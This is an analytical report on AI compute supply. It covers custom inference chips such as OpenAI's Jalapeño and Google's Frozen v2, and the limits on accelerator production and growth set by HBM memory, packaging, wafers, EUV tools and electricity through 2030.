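Liu's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had started early work on a chip and was talking to Samsung about manufacturing. In August, Anthropic confirmed that it was building a design team (The Standard, *Anthropic to build in house chip design team for Claude*) and hired a chip veteran from Google (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware*, 2026). The team had 15 people in November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude's Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic is using Claude to design its own AI chips* (2026) says the chips would both train and run Claude, which is a broader job than Jalapeño's.

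A custom chip appeals to Anthropic because it could fit the company's models more closely. An off-the-shelf chip may have slightly more or less memory than a given model needs, for example, according to SiliconANGLE. Anthropic has given no date for its first chip and says it will keep using other suppliers' hardware, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Is Hiring Engineers to Build Its Own AI Chips*. At OpenAI's pace, a project started in mid-2026 would reach tape-out in late 2027 and high-volume production around the end of 2029, so the chip should have almost no bearing on forecasts that put AGI before then.

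### Building the model into the chip

OpenAI designed Jalapeño to handle both prefill and decode because its engineers expected the balance between the two to keep changing, as it did when reasoning models and then agents became popular. Some operators use a separate group of chips for each, which works well while the balance stays the same.

A fixed-weight chip has the model's weights built into its circuits, so it doesn't have to fetch them from memory, and memory bandwidth no longer limits how fast it can use them. Multiplying by a fixed number also needs simpler circuits than multiplying by an arbitrary one. The chip still needs some ordinary memory for the user's conversation, which is different every time.

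Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, has demonstrated such hardware. Its first chip, shown in February 2026, contained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta had released in July 2024 and that was by then far behind the frontier. If 8 billion parameters fill one large chip, a trillion would fill about 125 at the same density. A factory would also have to make new chips whenever the developer retrained the model.

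Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, originally proposed a "Frozen" chip with a model's weights embedded in it, according to The Decoder. In July 2026, Woo and Liu revealed in *Google Plans New 'Frozen' Chip to Run Its AI Models* that the company was developing a less rigid version, Frozen v2, citing two people with direct knowledge of the project. Frozen v2 would fix the architecture of Google's Gemini models (the arrangement of layers and connections) in the circuits, but engineers could still load new weights. Google had reportedly not decided how much of the model to fix.

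Google is aiming for a much larger gain than Jalapeño's with a chip that has Gemini built into the silicon. The Next Web's *Google is building a chip with Gemini baked into the silicon* reports a target of 6 to 10 times as many tokens per unit of power as Google's latest TPUs, with deployment in 2028 at the earliest. The chip is unfinished. Google regards this generation partly as a trial and plans to make far fewer of these chips than TPUs.

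The main risk is that models change faster than chips. Ordinary chips will also improve before 2028. If their efficiency rises 30% a year, which is the long-run rate for cost-effectiveness, a 6- to 10-fold advantage in 2026 will shrink to between 3.6- and 5.9-fold by the time Frozen v2 arrives. Better algorithms could then erode the rest. If they make inference three times as efficient each year, as they have done for training, ordinary chips running them will improve 3.9-fold a year (3 × 1.3), and a chip that could use none of the new methods would lose its remaining advantage in about 11 to 16 months.

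Frozen v2 should last longer than this worst case, because some improvements come from better data and training, which Google could deliver as new weights. The main problem would be a new architecture. Google can reduce this risk because it designs both the model and the chip, so it can keep the architecture stable for a few years. But it would then have to pass up better designs or run them only on TPUs.

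Demand for old models also makes fixed chips less risky. TechInsights points out that business customers often build their software around one model and want it to remain available. A chip that can run only last year's model could serve those customers while newer chips serve everyone else. That would save a developer money and power but do little to make the frontier model more capable.

### From efficiency to months

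An efficiency gain gives a developer compute that it would otherwise have had to wait for. If its compute grows by a factor *g* each year, a chip that multiplies the whole fleet's output by *k* is worth

years gained = ln *k* ÷ ln *g*

OpenAI's capacity has roughly tripled each year since 2023, so *g* is about 3. At that rate, a 1.9-fold gain equals 0.58 years of growth, or seven months, and a 1.5-fold gain equals a little over four months. If compute grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's capacity did in the year to November 2026, the 1.9-fold gain would equal about eight months.

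These sums assume that the developer replaces every chip it has. In practice the new chips will draw only a share *s* of the fleet's power, and total output rises by a smaller factor:

fleet gain = 1 − *s* + *s* × *k*

If Jalapeño drew a fifth of the fleet's power and did 1.9 times as much work per watt as the other chips, the fleet's output would rise by 18%. With compute tripling each year, that would save less than two months. The table gives the time saved for several gains and shares at the same growth rate.

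| Gain from the new chip | Whole fleet | Half of the fleet | A fifth of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.0 month | 0.5 months | 0.2 months |
| 1.5 times | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.0 month |
| 1.9 times | 7.0 months | 4.1 months | 1.8 months |
| 2.4 times | 9.6 months | 5.8 months | 2.7 months |

OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, so an inference chip could supply at most about half of the company's compute. A fifth is a generous estimate for 2027, because most of the production comes late in the year. If the share is a twentieth, the gain of 1.9 times is worth about two weeks.

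The table includes a row for 2.4 times because OpenAI has already sent a revised version of Jalapeño to the factory. Shan and colleagues expect it to do about 25% more work per watt than the version OpenAI tested, which would raise the ratio from 1.9 to nearly 2.4. But the revised chip should be compared with whatever OpenAI would otherwise have installed in late 2027, most likely Rubin or something newer. If it were 20% more efficient than that alternative, it would save two months if it made up the whole fleet and about two weeks if it made up a fifth. The 20% is only an illustration, because the public part of the SemiAnalysis analysis gives no single figure for Jalapeño's lead over Rubin.

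An inference chip can still help with training. Suppose customer demand stays fixed and Jalapeño does a fifth of the fleet's work, measured by power. It would need only about half as much power for that work, and OpenAI could use the power saved to run GPUs for research. Research compute would rise by about 19%, again worth just under two months. If faster, cheaper answers lead customers to ask for more of them, less power will be left for research, though the extra revenue could pay for more chips later.

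The gain also happens only once. A developer that becomes 1.9 times as efficient moves its schedule up by a fixed number of months, then continues at the same rate as before. To get further ahead of its old schedule, it would need each new generation of its chips to beat the chips it could have bought by a wider margin. OpenAI has a second chip well into development and a third planned, but Nvidia is also improving its products.

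Work per watt is the right measure for a developer that can't get more electricity. Shan and colleagues say OpenAI was in this position in August. For a company short of money, the better measure is work per dollar, on which Jalapeño and Rubin were about equal. Amazon's claimed savings of 30% to 40% would buy 1.4 to 1.7 times as much compute for the same money. That would be worth four to six months if the savings applied to the entire fleet and every kind of work.

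If memory is scarce, Jalapeño loses nearly all of its measured advantage over Nvidia's GB300. Jalapeño carries 216 gigabytes of HBM at 700 watts, or about 309 gigabytes per kilowatt. The GB300 carries 288 gigabytes at 1,400 watts, or about 206 per kilowatt. A megawatt of Jalapeño chips therefore needs 50% more memory than a megawatt of GB300s, an increase almost as large as the gain in work per watt. Per gigabyte of HBM, Jalapeño did only about 11% more work than the GB300 on DeepSeek R1 and 2% more on Kimi. A developer limited by its memory supply would gain about a month at best, and about a week if a fifth of its memory went to Jalapeño.

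A wafer shortage would also weaken the case for Jalapeño. Rubin's logic dies are about the same size as Jalapeño's and come from the same generation of TSMC's process. The revised Jalapeño die performs up to 13.4 × 10^15 operations per second at 4-bit precision and a Rubin die up to 17.5 × 10^15, so a Jalapeño wafer yields about a quarter less peak arithmetic than a Rubin wafer. Jalapeño may make up for some of this by keeping its circuits busier. But a design that saves power by running each die less intensively needs more dies to fill the same data centre.

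Zafar (2026) reports in *Google's 'Frozen V2' TPU hardwires SRAM onto silicon, ditching TSMC's CoWoS packaging* that Frozen v2 would do without TSMC's advanced packaging and use SRAM on the chip itself. That could help Google if packaging or HBM remained scarce in 2028. But because SRAM takes up so much space, the chip would probably need more wafer area for each model it runs.

Broadcom's experience suggests that power and buildings were at least part of the problem in 2026. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in September that the company could "ship significantly more" chips but wondered whether customers could deploy them on time (Millward 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). Tan also said that Broadcom would raise its forecast if it could secure more supply. When a customer already has chips waiting for a building, a better chip saves time only if it does more work with the space and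 power available.

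## Which inputs limit how many AI chips can be made and run?

Every accelerator needs a logic die, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a place on a packaging line and, once it is finished, a data centre with electricity. A surplus of one input can't replace another that is missing, so the scarcest input sets the limit:

working chips = the smallest number that any one input allows

Suppose one year's wafers are enough for 12 million accelerators, its memory for 8 million, its packaging for 9 million and its new power for 10 million. Developers get 8 million working chips, because memory is the scarcest input. If memory makers then raise their output by 50%, developers get 9 million chips, an increase of only 12.5%, because the packaging lines are full.

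The formula does not account for substitution. A developer short of memory can store a model's weights in fewer bits, and Google's planned Frozen v2 would not use HBM. But a new chip design takes a year or longer, so the formula is a fair guide within any one year.

### From wafer to finished chip

TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic wafers. It made the leading AI chips of 2025 on its 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes, which are names for manufacturing generations rather than measurements of any part of the chip. Epoch AI puts the price of a 3-nanometre wafer at about $20,000. Lithography machines print the circuits layer by layer with light, and the finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A wafer typically spends three or four months in the factory.

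Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. They thin dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, connect them vertically and bond about a dozen into a stack. One bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each of 12 layers succeeded 99% of the time, only 89% of stacks would work.

TSMC then places the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them. A mistake here is expensive because it can also destroy a good die and good memory.

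Epoch AI assumes that a finished logic wafer leaves the factory about 10 weeks before the accelerator is sold, and that packaging starts about 8 weeks before the sale. Including the months a wafer spends in the factory, it takes roughly half a year to get from blank wafer to sale, so manufacturers with spare capacity could respond to a surge in orders within about that time. Manufacturers without spare capacity have to build more, and a new wafer factory takes two to three years, according to *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (techsoda, 2026).

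### Who used the components in 2025

Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90% of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies.

To get these shares, Epoch AI's researchers estimated how many of each chip the four companies had sold, mostly from their revenue, and added the chips and parts that Nvidia and AMD held in stock. They multiplied each total by the wafer area, memory and packaging that one chip needs. Then they divided by world supply in the months when manufacturers would have used those parts:

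- Logic: 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, calculated from TSMC's revenue, its prices and its share of the market.
- Packaging: 580,000 to 625,000 wafers, based on industry reports of TSMC's capacity.
- HBM: about $31.6 billion, based on Micron's estimates of the size of the market.

Because many of these inputs are uncertain, the researchers repeated the calculation with values drawn at random from plausible ranges and reported the median.

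Packaging limited the four companies more than logic wafers did, because they already used 90% of the packaging supply but only 12% of the wafers. They could have doubled their wafer use by outbidding phone and PC makers for another 12% of the supply, but there wasn't enough packaging left to double their use of it at any price.

The memory estimate is weaker evidence of a shortage than the packaging estimate. Using a high share of packaging capacity means the production lines are busy, but the memory estimate measures the four companies' share of total HBM sales. Since HBM goes almost entirely into AI chips, that share would have been large even if memory makers had been struggling to find customers. Evidence of a memory shortage has to come from prices and order books.

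Quarterly figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) show that packaging was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's packaging output. Their share fell to roughly 80–85% after TSMC expanded its packaging capacity. Memory supply tightened as packaging eased. The four designers took nearly all the HBM in the second half of 2025, partly because they were making chips with more memory and partly because US export controls had cut off Chinese buyers.

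### Why memory makers can't catch up quickly

Spending on components for the four companies' AI chips rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for around $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI divides the spending as follows:

| Component | First quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52% | 63% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Logic dies | 14% | 13% |
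| Other parts | 15% | about 10% |

The 63% could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if all the cost estimates were wrong in the least favourable directions. Much of the rise comes from each chip carrying more memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM, and its B300 has 288. Epoch AI also estimates that the total memory bandwidth of the AI chips shipped has grown 4- to 4.5-fold a year.

Memory makers have made more HBM by using wafers that would have gone to ordinary DRAM. But Micron has said that a gigabyte of HBM3E, the generation on the B300, takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of DDR5, the standard memory in new PCs and servers. Each extra gigabyte of HBM made this way therefore means about three fewer gigabytes of ordinary DRAM.

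Other memory buyers are now bidding up prices too. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that buyers with contracts paid $8.70 for a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip in October 2025 and $48 eleven months later. That is a rise from about $4 to $24 per gigabyte. Because HBM needs three times as much wafer area per gigabyte, a manufacturer would have to charge about $72 per gigabyte to earn the same revenue from a wafer, up from $13 in October 2025. At that price, the memory for one B300 would cost around $21,000. Long-term contracts may protect large buyers from such prices for a while, but memory makers now have less reason to convert more lines to HBM.

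More wafers would solve the memory shortage, but they require new clean rooms, which take years to build and equip. Money isn't the obstacle. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62.1 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The company planned to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in all of 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025. Customers have also reportedly offered to pay for its new production lines and EUV machines.

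Memory makers also have good reason to be careful about building factories. A factory ordered at the height of a boom may open during a slump, when memory sells for little more than it costs to make. By late October, SK Hynix's share price had fallen by just over half from its mid-2026 peak, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow. Long-term contracts reduce the risk, but they also leave less memory for developers that try to buy later. SK Hynix has such contracts for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity.

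### When the shortage might end

SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to peak in 2027 and last through 2030, according to TechSpot's *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027 and continue through 2030* (2026). Gerry Chen, who runs the Taiwanese memory company Team Group, expects the worst period to end in mid-2027 and supply to match demand no earlier than the second half of 2028. Chen said in November that suppliers weren't delivering the full amounts in Team Group's contracts, so the company had to buy the rest on the open market for 30% to 50% more.

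Both executives profit from high prices, and a forecast of a long shortage encourages customers to sign long contracts. The fivefold price increase is better evidence of a shortage, but it doesn't show how long the shortage will last. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School expects new factories to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028 and notes that memory booms have always ended once new supply arrived. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also identifies overcapacity as a risk.

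SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, argues that the next downturn will be milder because AI customers increasingly order custom memory, which ties production to actual demand. He also admitted that nobody knows exactly how long the shortage will last (赵, *海力士CEO：存储短缺将持续到2030年底，之后需求也无需担心*). His argument depends on AI spending holding up, because customers may cut custom orders if their budgets shrink. AGI forecasts should probably treat memory as scarce through 2027 and allow for anything from a glut to a continued shortage after 2028.

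### The crowded 3-nanometre lines

AI chip designers easily got the logic wafers they needed in 2025 because they needed so few. Wafers are getting harder to obtain as designers move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. AMD's MI350 and Google's seventh-generation TPU already use it, and Nvidia's Rubin is starting to. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC made about 400,000 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 576,000 on the older 5-nanometre lines that supplied most AI chips until then.

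Apple and other phone designers use the same production lines, as do makers of ordinary processors. Demand for ordinary processors is growing because AI agents run programs and use software tools between calls to the model. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company was working with customers to divide wafers among the different kinds of processor. An AI developer that outbids other buyers for every wafer could therefore run short of the processors its own agents need.

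TSMC is converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work and adding factories, with the next due to start production in the first half of 2027. But the company expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026).

Packaging is also still a constraint. Wei told analysts in July 2026 that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". A falling growth rate helps explain this. Based on the midpoints of the ranges Epoch AI collected, TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew 159% in 2024, from about 14,500 wafers a month to 37,500, and 87% in 2025, to 70,000. The forecast for the end of 2026 was about 100,000, an increase of 43%.

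Wei welcomed Intel's competing packaging technology, EMIB-T, because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. Customers that use Intel's packaging still need logic dies, usually from TSMC, so extra packaging capacity at Intel could lengthen the queue for 3-nanometre wafers.

### The machines that make the chips

Chip factories also need equipment, including EUV machines. ASML (2026) said in July that it could make around 65 of its standard EUV machines in 2026, planned to add 30% to that capacity for 2027 and was considering another 30% for 2028. Those increases would raise capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. Memory makers now use EUV for their most advanced DRAM, so they compete with TSMC for these machines.

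Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that by October ASML expected its planned output for both 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand. Some customers were already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030. ASML was looking for ways to expand further in 2028, but it depends on specialised suppliers such as the German company Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for the EUV machines. ASML also sells upgrades, which are the fastest way to get installed machines to process more wafers.

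TSMC told analysts in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans. In October it said the supply of chipmaking tools was tight, but it kept its spending plans and said it had prepared with suppliers well in advance, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript of the call. A company that decides in 2027 to build an extra factory may have to wait for tools, however much it is willing to pay, while companies that reserved theirs early can expand as planned.

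All these accounts may overstate demand. Wei joked in July that every customer told the truth about how many chips it needed, but that all the truths together were "not a truth". Several companies may each plan to win the same business, and a buyer that expects to receive only part of its order has a reason to order more. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand, taking into account customers' finances and access to electricity. In October, that estimate still exceeded supply.

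### Power and the grid

A data centre like OpenAI's in Abilene takes about two years to build. Connecting it to the grid can take longer, because the utility may need new power lines, substations and transformers, and a large customer may have to wait behind others.

A developer can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power at the site, usually with gas turbines. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines, and by 2025 buyers already faced waits of several years. Smaller turbines, piston engines and fuel cells are often easier to get, but their electricity tends to be more expensive.

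Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, which is funded largely by utilities, estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. Four gigawatts is about the output of four large nuclear reactors. By Epoch AI's rule that a site needs 2.5 times the power rating of its chips, 4 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and 16 gigawatts would run about 4.6 million.

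A cluster of 100,000 H100s, a plausible size for a leading training run in 2025, needs about 175 megawatts. The power of the largest run would have to grow 1.9-fold each year to reach 4 gigawatts, the low end of the range, five years later, and 2.5-fold each year to reach 16 gigawatts, the high end. If chips also did 30% more work per watt each year, training compute would grow between 2.4-fold and 3.2-fold a year. That is well below the recent fivefold rate, so matching it would take more than 16 gigawatts, much longer training runs or faster gains in efficiency.

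Bengio and colleagues list energy among the bottlenecks that could slow AI progress before 2030. The best argument against energy being a hard limit is that AI developers can afford to pay far more for electricity than most other customers. If the price of electricity doubled from 8 to 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, running an H100 for five years would cost another $6,100. But a $34,000 chip that lasts five years loses about $6,800 in value each year, so leaving it idle for a year to wait for a cheap grid connection would cost more than paying double for power throughout its life.

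Developers can also use spare grid capacity. Utilities build enough power stations for a few very hot or cold days, and much of that equipment is idle the rest of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris et al., Duke University, 2025) estimates that US grids could supply 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers cut their annual use by an average of 0.25%, equivalent to switching off completely for about 22 hours a year. During those hours, a data centre could use batteries or its own generators, or pause a training run. Splitting one training run among several sites would also help, because no single grid connection would have to carry 4 gigawatts.

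Even with these solutions, permits, local opposition and a shortage of electricians can delay a site whose owner has plenty of money. OpenAI was short of power in August 2026, and Broadcom's chief executive doubted in September that customers could deploy all the chips Broadcom could supply. TSMC sent staff to inspect American data centres and their power supplies, and reported in October that the large cloud companies were well prepared. Both accounts could be true, because a cloud company that reserved land and grid connections years ago may be short of chips, while a fast-growing AI developer may have chips on order and nowhere to install them.

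Worldwide, power looks easier to expand than memory or advanced wafers. Developers can get electricity from gas, solar panels and batteries, nuclear plants or the existing grid, in many countries and from many suppliers. Only three companies supply HBM, and all the most advanced chip factories depend on one company for EUV machines. A power shortage is therefore more likely to delay or relocate particular sites, while a memory shortage reduces the total number of accelerators available worldwide.

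## How long can the supply of computing power keep growing this fast?

Shortages of memory, packaging and electricity have not stopped AI compute from growing quickly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to figures Epoch AI published in October 2026. It rose about sixfold in 2023, in the rush after ChatGPT's release. Growth may have slowed a little more since 2024, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips reached customers.

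The leading developers have grown faster than the world as a whole. OpenAI went from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, a 17-fold increase. Epoch AI estimates how much compute each of the five best-equipped developers used in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
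| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Assuming chips take three months to install, roughly 16 million were running worldwide at the time, so these five developers had a little under 40% of the total. The rest served cloud customers, smaller developers and older uses of AI, such as choosing which ads to show people.

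Spending has kept pace so far. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year and OpenAI's at threefold. Most of the chips these two companies use belong to large cloud companies, whose capital spending (on buildings and equipment) is the best single guide to future supply. Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expected to spend $720–740 billion in all of 2026.

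Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, about 37% more than in 2026. Epoch AI has found that compute per dollar improves by 30% a year over the long run and has recently improved by 49% a year. At these rates, a 37% rise in spending would increase new compute by a factor of 1.8 to 2.0, well below the recent factor of 2.5. The trillion may be too low, since the companies raised their plans for 2026 by at least $80 billion between January and July. But memory prices are rising, so each dollar may buy less compute than it would at these rates.

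### Growth by taking a larger share

A developer can increase its compute faster than the world does by taking a larger share of the total. In May 2026, Epoch AI argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had been doing this and would run out of room within a few years. Suppose the two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's stock triples:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

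Their share, 15–20% at the end of 2025, would reach 27% after one year, 47% after three and 80% after 4.8 years, around the end of 2030. The date depends heavily on how fast the world's stock grows. If the stock grew only 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the year to November 2026, their share would reach 80% in early 2029. The limit also comes sooner if rivals grow as fast. Five developers that start with a combined 38% and quadruple their compute each year would have 80% by the middle of 2028.

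A developer can gain compute without any increase in the world's supply. Anthropic, for example, agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The hourly price of renting a GPU also rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, which suggests that the leading developers were outbidding other users.

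Once their share stops rising, the leading developers can grow only as fast as the world's supply. To keep quadrupling, they would need the whole chip industry to quadruple its output each year, and the required growth in spending follows from the gain in compute per dollar:

growth in spending = growth in compute ÷ growth in compute per dollar = 4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1

If chips improve at the faster rate of 49% a year, spending would have to grow 2.7 times each year, so Epoch AI's conclusion that it would have to more than double every year is cautious. Epoch AI expects total spending on AI chips and data centres to be perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1% of the world's annual output. If spending then grew 2.7 times each year, it would reach $7 trillion in 2029 and nearly $20 trillion in 2030, close to a fifth of what the world produces today. Even if it only doubled each year, it would reach $8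 trillion in 2030.

The economy could afford such sums only if AI had already made it much richer. AI revenue is growing fast enough to make this possibility worth considering. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. But $47 billion is less than a twentieth of the trillion dollars the industry is about to spend each year. Slower growth is much more likely, though even flat spending would keep adding to the stock of computing power.

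AI chip designers can also take a larger share of the world's advanced wafers. They have more room to grow here, since the four main designers used only about 12% of the supply in 2025. If new compute grows 2.5-fold a year and compute per wafer rises 30% a year, their use of wafers will rise 1.9-fold a year. At that rate they would need every advanced wafer by late 2028 if supply stayed flat, or by the end of 2029 if supply grew 20% a year. Competing bids from phone and PC makers would drive up wafer prices long before then.

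### Bigger projects take longer

A developer that needs a few hundred GPUs can rent them the same day. One that needs millions may have to wait for someone to build a factory. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lead time, from planning a project to using the result, for different amounts of spending on compute:

| What the developer needs | Spending | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
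| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | about $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On these figures, each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year. These delays accumulate because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once. They will probably pay for a tenfold increase, then wait to see whether the resulting AI earns money before deciding on the next. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute when Epoch AI made the estimate, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would postpone this to about 2035.

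OpenAI has not slowed down yet. It planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple what it spent in 2025. One reason is that it rents data centres that other companies started building years earlier, so it avoids much of the wait. Investors have also been more willing to commit money early than the argument assumes. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Much of the lending came before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

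Money can shorten construction too. xAI completed the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes one to two years. Epoch AI acknowledged that the effect of lead times might be only half as large as it estimated.

Chip factories take years to build. TSMC kept its capital spending roughly flat in the years after 2021, and cut it slightly in 2023 and 2024, just as its customers began to order far more AI chips. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* blames that decision for much of the shortage in 2026. TSMC raised its spending by 37% in 2025, to $41 billion, and in January 2026 planned to spend $52–56 billion that year. Wei said the 2026 spending would add almost no capacity in 2026, a little in 2027 and a significant amount only in 2028 and 2029.

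TSMC has good reason to expand carefully, because nearly all of a chipmaker's costs come from its factories and equipment, and it can't save much by running them less when demand falls. Wei admitted he was "very nervous" about whether demand was real. If TSMC builds too little, it loses some possible profit, while its customers lose the revenue they could have earned with more chips. In early 2026, TSMC's spending was growing about half as fast as the cloud companies' spending, so growth in chip supply is more likely to slow before 2030 than one would expect from the cloud companies' budgets.

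### Earlier forecasts of a slowdown

Forecasters have expected compute growth to slow before. *AI and Compute*, published in January 2022 by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined OpenAI's finding that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grew about 11.5-fold a year. Lohn and Musser calculated that if the trend continued, a single training run would cost as much as US GDP before the end of the decade. They concluded that the trend could last a few more years at most and that the slowdown might already have begun.

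The CSET report was right that training compute could not keep growing 11.5-fold a year. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, so growth at that rate would have produced a training run of about 6 × 10^28 FLOP in 2025, more than a hundred times what xAI used for Grok 4. But scaling was not nearly over. Compute still grew about 1,600-fold in the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or 4.4-fold a year, because developers became willing to spend billions of dollars where they had once spent millions.

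Epoch AI's share argument could fail in the same way if budgets jump again, but there is much less room for such a jump. A leading training run in 2020 cost a few million dollars, so spending could rise a thousandfold with little notice outside the industry. A rise that large isn't possible when spending is already close to 1% of world output.

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, reports a more optimistic view, that compute can keep growing at its present rate until 2030. One well-known basis for this optimism is *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a 2024 Epoch AI study that examined power, chip production, data and the delays inside large clusters. It found that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, and reaching it would require training compute to grow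 three- to fourfold a year from 2025. The study therefore supports rapid growth until 2030, but at a rate somewhat below the fivefold annual growth seen since 2020.

The two views are also compatible because they concern different quantities. A developer can keep enlarging its biggest training run for a year or two after growth in its total compute slows, by giving that run a larger fraction of its chips. Epoch AI expects this to keep training compute growing fivefold for some time. It would leave a smaller fraction of the chips for experiments and customers.

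### New factories

Elon Musk has proposed the most ambitious way to increase chip supply. At Tesla's annual meeting in November 2025, he said the company would probably have to build its own giant chip factory, the Terafab, because its suppliers couldn't make enough chips even in the best case. He has talked of starting with 100,000 wafers a month, which would be three-quarters of TSMC's output from its 3-nanometre lines at the end of 2025.

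Epoch AI estimates that a new leading-edge factory takes four to five years, so the Terafab would start adding meaningfully to supply around 2030 at the earliest. Tesla has never run a chip factory, so the project could easily take longer. The Terafab would also need EUV machines from ASML, which expects to be short of them through 2028. If ASML can't make more, the Terafab could get only machines that would otherwise go to TSMC, Samsung or the memory makers.

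The project could still increase supply indirectly. Stratechery argues that TSMC will build faster only if it fears losing customers, and that the cloud companies should therefore help Samsung or Intel become serious competitors. However, getting a chip to work on another company's process takes years and may result in a worse chip.

TSMC is also reportedly interested in making memory. A fourth large supplier would help ease the shortage of HBM, which is now the scarcest part. But a memory factory that TSMC approved in early 2027 would probably not open before 2029 or 2030, by which time the existing memory makers expect their own new factories to be running. Neither project is likely to change the amount of compute available before 2029.

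### What a sudden stop would cost

War, an accident or a financial crisis could interrupt supply much more abruptly. The damage would depend on how much compute the world already has, because installed chips keep working when factories stop. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, the stock will rise from about 20 million H100-equivalents to about 53 million by the end of the year. Another year of the same growth would add about 83 million and bring the stock to about 137 million.

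The table gives rough estimates of what would happen instead if a shock began in January 2027.

| Shock | New compute lost | How long | Stock at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 137 million |
| Blockade of Taiwan for several months | about 90% | 6–12 months | 62–99 million |
| War that destroys Taiwan's chip factories | about 90% at first | 3–5 years | 62 million |
| Shortage of gas and helium | 0–10% | under a year | 128–137 million |
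| Capital spending falls by half | about 75% | 2–3 years | 75 million |

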